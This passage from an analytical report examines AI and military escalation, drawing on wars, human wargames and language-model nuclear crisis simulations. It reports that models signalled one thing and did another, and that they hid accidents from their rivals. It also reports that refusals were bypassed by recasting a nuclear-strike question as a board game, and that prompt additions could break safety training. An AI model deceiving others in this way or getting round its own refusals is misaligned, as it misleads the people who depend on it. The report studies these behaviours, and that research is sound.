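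### Whether a machine has caused a step up

In no publicly known case has a machine's own action escalated a war. In Zaporizhzhia, software may have chosen what to hit, but the war did not escalate. At Minab, people approved a target from a faulty list during a large attack their leaders had already ordered. The major escalations in these wars, such as India's strike on Nur Khan or Iran's closure of the strait, were decisions that governments announced or defended as their own.

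That record offers limited reassurance, because governments have reason to claim control over what their forces do and rarely publish the logs that could prove otherwise. Public evidence also can't show how AI affected the decisions themselves. An American president who believes that software can find 1,000 targets on the first day may expect a short war and be more willing to start one. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If so, AI would have contributed to escalation indirectly, by making leaders overconfident. But the American and Israeli governments gave other reasons for attacking, chiefly Iran's nuclear programme and missiles, and no published document ties the decision to Maven.

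Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) that opaque AI systems raise the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation. The wars so far are not enough evidence to confirm or refute this. Only two were fought between nuclear-armed states or came near a nuclear arsenal, and no war had large forces on both sides that could return fire without human approval.

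### Tempo and the length of wars

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI let American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". On this view, a faster campaign should end sooner, before the enemy recovers or its allies join in. But commanders who run out of targets without winning may look for new kinds of target.

The war in Iran gives some support to the second reading. By July, according to O'Connor, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, though Iran was still fighting. Trump had threatened power plants and bridges after more than a month in which thousands of strikes on other targets failed to reopen the strait. American commanders in Korea similarly widened their target list when the war turned against them, and they did so without AI. But running short of targets did not by itself widen the war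 in Iran, since the fighting after July remained below its March level.

These wars offer less support for the claim that AI brings a quick end to fighting. In Iran, the first ceasefire took over five weeks, and *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran* (Turse, 2026) describes the June agreement as a return to the prewar situation, with no nuclear deal. Arquilla counts the campaign among many in which bombing alone failed to win. India and Pakistan stopped fighting within four days, after mediators and a hotline gave them a way out that both could present as success. In Ukraine, each army has adapted to the other's drones about as fast as they improved, and the war was in its fifth year when the drones reached Zaporizhzhia.

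## Wargames and survey experiments with people

Researchers can give similar groups of people the same invented crisis, vary one fact about the machines in it between groups, and compare the decisions. A real war doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody can rerun, for example, the first day of the 2026 war in Iran without Maven to see what American commanders would have done.

In a wargame, players act as commanders or ministers and decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. Two teams may play against each other while an umpire rules on the results, or a single team may respond to events the organisers have scripted. Players must argue for their choices, so the organisers learn their reasons as well as their decisions. In a survey experiment, each respondent works alone, reading a short account of a crisis and answering questions about it. Researchers randomly assign respondents different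 versions of the account. With enough respondents, a clear difference in the average answers probably comes from the difference between the versions.

### Losing a drone or losing a crew

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether military planners respond less harshly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams, each playing a US planning cell. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance plane over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams read that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan.

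None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them would also have sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. The sample was tiny, but if three of the seven teams would have called for strikes whatever kind of plane they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed-aircraft games.

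The players' discussions help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia the bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, that doing nothing would invite further attacks. Teams that had lost a crew spoke more emotionally, but they too spent most of their time discussing how to prevent another attack, and they chose targets that would limit Katunian casualties.

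The crews of the crewed aircraft died in these games, so the games could not separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of the deaths. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey experiment with 158 US military officers, who chose one of five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when rescuers had saved the pilot. Real events fit this pattern. Russia took no visible action after Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but it bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later. President Trump likewise cited the lack of a crew after Iran shot down a Global Hawk drone in 2019.

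Drones can also become more tempting targets when attackers expect a mild response, and Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another wargame. In a later book, quoted by Seed Daily, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". A government can then do more to its rival before people die.

### RAND's game with thinking machines

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame in which both sides had many autonomous systems, and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They concluded that the speed of these systems had led to inadvertent escalation. They also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an enemy wants to de-escalate.

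The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, gives a move-by-move account of the game, in which China was trying to impose its will on East Asia against the United States and its allies. During an exercise around the Senkaku Islands, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous mode to show resolve, but China only watched. China then followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, a move the American side could see no point in.

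When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, while the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if play had continued.

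This sequence shows the effects of misunderstanding and of uncrewed targets more clearly than those of speed. The American side could not interpret a move that an AI had chosen. China seems to have regarded attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk, but the attacks brought in allied forces that later killed a Chinese crew. The allies sank the submarine because they had decided China's behaviour was unacceptable, not because a machine reacted too fast for anyone to stop it.

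RAND's researchers also considered how the risk of escalation depends on who makes the decisions and who is physically at risk. They judged escalation least likely when people decide and machines do the fighting, because people can intervene and losing machines matters less than losing people. The worst combination is machines deciding while people are in the line of fire. In the game, the allies were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. The allies' caution put them at a disadvantage, since China could choose when to escalate and they mostly reacted.

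### Why the two games point in different directions

Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that machines help contain a crisis, while RAND's suggest that they help it spread. The results differ mostly because the two games tested different things.

| | Lin-Greenberg's games | RAND's game |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | People | People, with China leaving many choices to AI |
| What was lost | One aircraft, with or without a crew | An uncrewed ship, uncrewed aircraft, then a crewed submarine |
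| Could the enemy respond? | No | Yes, over several moves |
| Outcome | Milder plans after losing a drone | Missile attacks on fleets |

Lin-Greenberg's players knew what Katunia had done and had half an hour to discuss it. Their restraint is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis where software chooses the moves or a ship's crew has seconds to react. RAND did not run a comparison game in which the same countries fought without autonomous systems, so its game cannot show that autonomy made the outcome worse.

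The results differ on one point, as the loss of uncrewed craft in RAND's game eventually led the allies to kill people. Lin-Greenberg allows that repeated attacks on drones could bring a harsher response, particularly if the losses started to hamper military operations. The allies in RAND's game were also responding to a campaign against Japanese shipping, which mattered more than a few lost aircraft. To find out how long restraint lasts, researchers would need to vary the number of drones lost, which neither game did.

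### Facing a rival whose AI is unknown

CSIS held crisis games in 2023 with a total of 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played a nuclear-armed state defending an ally against a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups that received the same information, except that only one group knew how far the rival had adopted AI.

In the opening crisis, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in overall severity. But players who did not know the rival's capabilities chose more mid-level signals (60 per cent of their choices, against 36 per cent in the other group) because they wanted to probe what the rival could do. When the rival later launched widespread conventional strikes, this group chose a significantly harder military response.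 Its members argued for "escalating to de-escalate", or striking hard to make the rival stop. Both groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk.

CSIS treats the similar choices in the opening crisis as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The design cannot support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival that used AI. A game with so few players could also miss a moderate difference. The harder response to unknown AI also calls for caution, because it was the only significant result among the six main comparisons CSIS reported. Even if there were no real effects, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The finding is plausible, since people who cannot judge an enemy may prefer to weaken it, but it needs a larger test.

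*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) used survey experiments with US national security practitioners to study how experts respond to information from AI systems and to actions that such systems carry out. According to a summary from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, the use of AI by either friendly or rival forces significantly affected the experts' decisions in a crisis. This effect could favor restraint or escalation, because blaming a machine could make an incident easier to forgive or make the machine's owner look reckless.

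### Taking advice from an algorithm

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that they should use it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both among 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to identify aircraft. After answering, they received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers.

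People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, a tendency called automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI might increase automation bias. But the researchers did not assign participants their level of knowledge, so people who had learned about AI may have differed in other ways.

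*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment that gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm more closely matched how much it deserved. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it.

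Other explanations are possible. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. The public had answered by mid-2023, when fewer people were used to language models. Cadets also took a median of only 12 minutes to complete the whole survey. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Officers may stop checking a system that has been accurate for months, and a short survey cannot reproduce that experience. The cadets' results are therefore weak evidence about how a Patriot crew would behave after long training to trust its computer.

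### Nuclear threats made through a machine

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether something like Schelling's "little black box" makes a nuclear threat more believable. They surveyed two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft.

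Respondents first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order.

The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the threat under Putin's control.

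| | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing Russia's line | Lower | No significant difference | 9 percentage points lower |
| Expected chance of a launch by mistake | 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

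The 2023 survey stressed that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence in 2024 to make the test harder, and the automated threat no longer deterred the public significantly better than the human one. MPs thought Russia was about equally likely to use nuclear weapons under either threat, at just under 40 per cent, but they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when there was no human to reason with, or that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. They did not test either explanation.

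Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the 2023 survey, 54 per cent of respondents supported crossing Russia's line after the vague warning, compared with 45 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they increased public support for higher British military spending.

The experiment made automation look more useful than it might be in practice. Respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government would find hard to prove. The public's fear of accidents could also make the threat less effective. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that such fear might encourage people to give in, but a machine that may fire even when NATO complies offers little of the assurance that Lonergan considers essential.

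### How far the results apply to a real war

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that the low stakes of a wargame may make players more willing to take risks. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series of games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which some players could hack a rival's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. No government has used nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed rival, so these percentages are a poor forecast of what leaders would do.

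Comparisons between two versions of a game are more trustworthy than the raw percentages because the stakes are equally low in both, but the measured size of an effect can still be wrong. Players do not grieve for an invented crew as a country grieves for real people, so Lin-Greenberg's games may understate how much a death changes the response. Even so, the restraint after drone losses is better supported than the other findings here, since it appeared in wargames, a survey of officers and real incidents.

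Samples from the general public can indicate how elites would respond, at least on some questions. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer of 162 effects tested on both the public and elites. More than 98 per cent pointed in the same direction for both groups, and almost 90 per cent did not differ in size. But other studies have found larger gaps on nuclear questions, and the MPs' answers about automated threats differed from the public's. Nationality may matter more. Lin-Greenberg, Horowitz and Schwartz sampled American or British experts, so their results show little about how Chinese or Russian commanders would react.

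Each kind of wargame is suited to only some questions. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against using games about combat to study deterrence or the control of escalation. Political and military questions require different information, and it is very hard to design one game that handles both rigorously. Some games are used mainly to gather expert judgment. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on one by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, in which experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused to. Their advice was informed, but the game did not measure how many accidents such rules would prevent.

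Designers also decide in advance what the AI can do. For two tactical games at RAND, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game to represent autonomous vehicles (*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). How well those vehicles fought depended partly on the numbers the designers had chosen.

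In *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), the journalist Joshua Keating describes playing a Chinese general in a Hoover Institution game about Taiwan in autumn 2025. The players tried to be cautious, but the script had an AI-enabled system malfunction and fire on an American vessel, killing some people on board. American politicians demanded revenge, and the two countries came to the brink of war. Because the organisers scripted the malfunction, the game could show how people might respond to such an accident but not how likely one is.

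## Crisis simulations played by language models

Language models can replay a crisis far more often than human players can, and researchers can read the reasoning that a model writes before each move. Since 2024, nuclear attacks have been frequent in some of these simulations and almost absent in others, sometimes with the same model.

### The first two studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each run an invented country for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first, even when the scenario began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched no nuclear attacks. Such attacks made up about 0.2 per cent or less of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 per cent of those taken by a version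 of GPT-4 without safety training. Rivera and colleagues note that people tend to be more cautious in similar games, but they did not test human players themselves.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and three OpenAI models responded to the same simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let a new AI weapon find targets automatically, but all three models were also more likely to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. These mixed results make it too simple to say that models are more aggressive than experts, as later researchers have done when citing the study.

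The models simulated groups of people poorly. When Lamparth and colleagues had a model write out a team's discussion, the imaginary players agreed with each other in a "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the team's decisions.

### Two models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play against opponents that could respond. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had far more nuclear warheads and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

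On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, then announced a signal and took an action. The two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action. A signal could therefore build or damage a reputation for honesty, but it could not warn the rival of the action it accompanied.

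The models chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven involved diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The remaining ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a value that the models could not see. The side whose option had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game.

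Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a side chose a nuclear step, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a step one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the step was accidental.

In nine games, the models were told only that play would end within 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the model holding more territory at the deadline won. The table's win counts exclude each model's game against itself.

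| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Full nuclear war | Never | Twice, by accident | Once, by choice |

Claude won its open-ended games by keeping its word when the stakes were low, then going further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games because it mostly held back while its rivals took territory. Deadlines reversed its results. It lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude but won all three with a deadline. With deadlines, the highest level of escalation it reached in a typical game rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening enemy cities.

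GPT-5.2 lost six games, including all four that were open-ended. If deadlines had made no difference, there would have been only a 3 per cent chance of this. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and the side that struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat meant the end of the regime and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario.

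### Concessions and accidents

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move they made was to return their forces to their starting positions, and this made up about 7 per cent of all moves. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules of Payne's game offer a simpler explanation. A concession scored lower than any other move, so it lost territory unless the rival conceded too, and no ending left both sides better off. Several scenarios also included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or invite new challenges. The models therefore had little of the shared interest that Schelling's kind of bargaining depends on. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but an ending counted as a disaster for both only if both chose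 full nuclear war on the same turn.

A related criticism is that the Cold War setting pushed the models towards aggression. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently in the same setting. In the scenario about keeping the trust of allies, for example, Claude and Gemini escalated quickly, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond the lowest nuclear rung. This shows that the models differ, but it does not establish whether they would all have escalated as much under rules that rewarded a settlement.

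Of the three full nuclear wars, Gemini chose one deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario that warned of an imminent enemy attack. The other two happened because the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's choices. In one game, the rule raised a final nuclear warning by one rung to full nuclear war, and in the other it raised an "expanded nuclear campaign" by three. GPT-5.2 therefore never chose to destroy an enemy's cities, but the campaign it chose consisted of several nuclear strikes on military targets, which GPT-5.2 described as "controlled" in its written reasoning.

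Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts suggested that the models consider telling their rivals that a move had been unintended, but none did, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. In one game GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident had created a "madman" window, since the rival might now expect it to escalate unpredictably. When India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake in 2022, it did admit the error, though only after two days.

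### What the 95 per cent figure counts

Press reports on Payne's study, and War on the Rocks after them, said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London, where Payne works, described nuclear threats or signalling instead. Both versions have a basis in the paper, because two different counts come to 20 of the 21 games. Both sides made at least a nuclear signal, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 20 games. At least one side also reached the part of the escalation ladder that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, or went higher, in 20 games. The exception was the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

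The count of games with nuclear use is still too high, because two rungs in that part of the ladder, the "strategic nuclear threat" and the "final nuclear warning", involve no nuclear strike. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat and nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games and no strike followed, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 games, or 81 per cent. The count also appears to include steps that the accident rule imposed.

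Nuclear strikes were common in these games, though perhaps slightly less so than press reports suggested. Most were limited attacks on military targets. Full nuclear war occurred in at most three games, or 14 per cent.

Nuclear attacks also rarely made an opponent back down. After one side used nuclear weapons at the tactical level or higher, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 4 of 28 cases.

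### Eight models and 380,000 answers

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice one question at a time. The team, from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that promotes "agentic warfare", wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. They produced 9,514 prompts by placing different countries in each scenario and adding sentences that changed the pressure on the decision-maker. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options randomly reordered each time, giving about 380,000 answers.

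The escalation scenarios offered five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons, a situation close to the danger Posen described. In the answer Jensen and colleagues print, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended threatening nuclear force if the attacks continued and rejected an immediate nuclear strike as disproportionate.

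Baidu's ERNIE chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 per cent of its escalation answers, the lowest share of any model, and Zhipu AI's GLM did so in 23 per cent, the highest. A model picking at random would have done so in 40 per cent. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

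Jensen and colleagues did not define correct answers or have experts answer the same questions, so their rates can be used to compare the models with each other but not to judge which of them escalate too readily. A nuclear threat, for example, is not necessarily bad advice for a country that has just lost half its arsenal.

The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. They were less erratic than this suggests, since a model that gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time would give it in all five runs only about 44 per cent of the time. But for 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models, also recommended nuclear use most often.

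The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on the added sentences. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and just under 10 per cent for the United States. GLM's rate rose from 13 per cent for the United States to 55 per cent for North Korea. Some of the variation may reflect real policy, because Pakistan threatens early nuclear use and some answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It may also reflect how the models' training data portray each country. Officers who had such a model play North Korea in an exercise might overestimate the real government's readiness to make nuclear threats.

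Jensen and colleagues tested framing by adding two sentences, one describing a threat to the country's survival and one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together, the sentences increased the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

In crises, Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model, but it rejected arms-control agreements in 69 per cent of its answers. At least 99 per cent of each model's answers were against a country building nuclear weapons.

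### One model in three tests

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports a third test, which also used the same version of GPT-5.2. A model advises Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. The first nine rounds are fixed. The prompt states that Alpha's leaders expect to win, that a nuclear launch guarantees victory and that Beta cannot retaliate. It does not mention civilians.

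| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues | Touchent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Another model, over many turns | None | None, after nine scripted rounds |
| Goal | Gain territory or lose | None stated | Win |
| Options | 30, with eight concessions | Five, one without escalation | A scale from 0 to 10 |
| Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 | Reached that level in 1 of 6 open-ended appearances and 8 of 8 with a deadline | Under 0.01 per cent of answers | 93 to 100 per cent of answers |

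GPT-5.2 thus recommended nuclear use almost never or almost always, depending on the test. The table's figures for Payne's games count a game in which a model played itself as two appearances, and they may include nuclear threats that were not followed by a strike, but correcting for these could not eliminate the difference between the tests.

When a model plays against an opponent, escalation builds from turn to turn. In Payne's games, a model that had lost ground to a harsher rival faced a worse situation on the next turn and had more reason to escalate. Jensen's scenarios end with the first answer, so the models never faced the consequences of a nuclear threat. That may make their advice seem safer than it would be in a long crisis, since a threat that stays below the nuclear threshold can still lead an enemy to cross it.

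The goal probably matters even more. War on the Rocks described three tests in which models played two rival states, Red and Blue. In the first two, the players set their own aims and avoided escalation, even after Red had received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the organisers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. Touchent's prompt favours nuclear use more strongly, because a launch is always the surest way to win and the rules don't penalise it. A high launch rate there mostly shows that a model followed its given goal.

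The results are still relevant to real wars, where governments do have goals. A staff officer who asks a model how to win is giving it a goal, perhaps without listing everything the government would refuse to do to win.

A fixed list of options can also push a model into a sharper choice than it would make in its own words. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed included a nuclear element. Most combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, as when a model recommended diplomacy backed by pressure.

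Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but did answer when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic board game.

### Attempts to make models more cautious

Touchent tested whether a model's advice depended on the language of the question. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of runs in English and 13 per cent in Japanese. In Japanese, the models' reasoning often mentioned moral duty or the deaths of millions, although the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have shaped these associations, but the models never named either city, and nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data.

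Asking for advice in Japanese would be a poor safeguard, because five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. The results were also fragile, since instructing Claude Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. Instructing it to reason in Japanese about an English question lowered the rate only slightly, to 37 per cent.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two simple changes that users could make without much expertise. Both reduced escalation in a wargame similar to that of Rivera and colleagues, with 27 actions and 14 days. The test used a single small model without safety training, chosen because it was likely to escalate often, so the changes might do less for a model that is already more restrained. The study also did not measure whether the countries still achieved their other aims, which is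 a serious gap because a model can avoid escalation by giving the enemy whatever it wants. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's restraint made it lose every game against another model.

Developers could instead train a model to be peaceful. Carnegie Council (2024) considers this possible with existing methods but warns that the model would not stay peaceful for every input. A specially constructed scenario, or a few words of gibberish added to a prompt, might make it escalate. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines is consistent with this. Payne suspects, but cannot confirm from outside OpenAI, that safety training raised the model's threshold for escalation without ruling escalation out.

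### From simulated leaders to real staff

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model is therefore more likely to influence such a decision by advising staff than by making it. None of these simulations had a person read a model's advice and then decide. An officer might reject a reckless proposal or accept it out of automation bias, and games between models cannot show which is more likely.

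Officers would also use a different system, with its own instructions, documents and software tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that it may behave differently from the basic models they tested. Staff might ask it for summaries or drafts instead of having it choose from a list. A model could then affect the decision by leaving out a good option or making an enemy's move sound more hostile than it was, which neither Payne's games nor Jensen's questions would detect.

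The simulations are weak evidence about human leaders too. Payne finds support in the games for Schelling's ideas about commitment and Kahn's about escalation. But the models probably learned from the books of Schelling, Kahn and their successors, so one would expect them to produce similar arguments. Rivera and colleagues suspect that this literature, which covers escalation more than de-escalation, also makes models more aggressive. The literature cannot fully explain the aggression, because models with much the same training avoided escalation in the first two War on the Rocks tests.

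A model's written reasons do not reliably predict its next move. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often accurately described how it was losing but held back anyway.

As in wargames with people, comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than its overall rates. Jensen and colleagues asked every model the same questions, so the large difference between ERNIE and GLM is probably real for those versions and questions. It may not hold after an update. Companies have released newer models since these tests, and in the study by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory models while its successor, GPT-4, was among the least. A military that tested a model before adopting it would need to repeat the tests after every update, with the instructions and documents its staff use. It would also need to ask each question many times, because an officer who asks only once cannot tell whether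 the next answer would differ.

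## How far historical analogies can be trusted

Wargames and simulations cannot reproduce the stakes of a real war, so people who write about military AI often argue from history. Scharre and Lamberth, for example, say the closest historical analogy to AI today is the military use of industrial technology around 1900 and the attempts to control it. Such an analogy is an inference that two situations alike in some ways will also be alike in another. Political scientists have studied how leaders make these inferences and why they often make them badly.

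### How leaders reason from history

The best-known example is Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and were at war with him a year later. Levy, in *Learning and foreign policy*, notes that Harry Truman invoked the "lessons of Munich" over Korea, Anthony Eden over Suez and John Kennedy over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Korea became a long limited war, Suez ended in a humiliating British withdrawal and the Cuban crisis ended in a negotiated settlement, so the analogy was a poor guide to what would work.

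Leaders can also cite history to sell a policy they have chosen for other reasons, as E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* points out. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that analogies did more than sell President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 decision to send large ground forces to Vietnam. Khong interviewed senior officials and read declassified records of their discussions. Analogies helped these officials define the problem, judge the stakes and pick a response, and shaped their views on whether it would succeed, whether it was right and what might go wrong.

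The analogy with Korea was especially influential. It suggested that American troops could save a southern state from a northern attacker, but that pushing the North too hard would bring in China. Both ideas fit Johnson's choice of more troops and gradual bombing over a much heavier air campaign. The analogy was not just for the public, because officials used it among themselves. But they were trying to persuade one another, so even their private remarks may not show what convinced them.

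The military strategist Jeffrey Record examined major American uses of force from Korea to the 1999 war on Serbia and found considerable misuse of the Munich and Vietnam analogies. His worst example is the Johnson administration's use of Munich in 1965.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people remember what happened in a dramatic event but pay less attention to why it happened. A review of the book, published on The Cove, lists the related error of assuming that one event caused another because it came first. Vividness makes both errors more likely. Defense One (2018), drawing on the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, explains that people recall vivid or recent incidents easily and so give them too much weight.

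In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a remedy. Decision-makers should first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume, then list how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs. One of the book's examples is the swine flu scare of 1976, when a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford's government set out to vaccinate the whole country. The programme vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no epidemic came, and the government stopped it after some recipients developed a paralysing illness. Officials listing the differences from 1918 could have started with the fact that the virus had not spread beyond the base.

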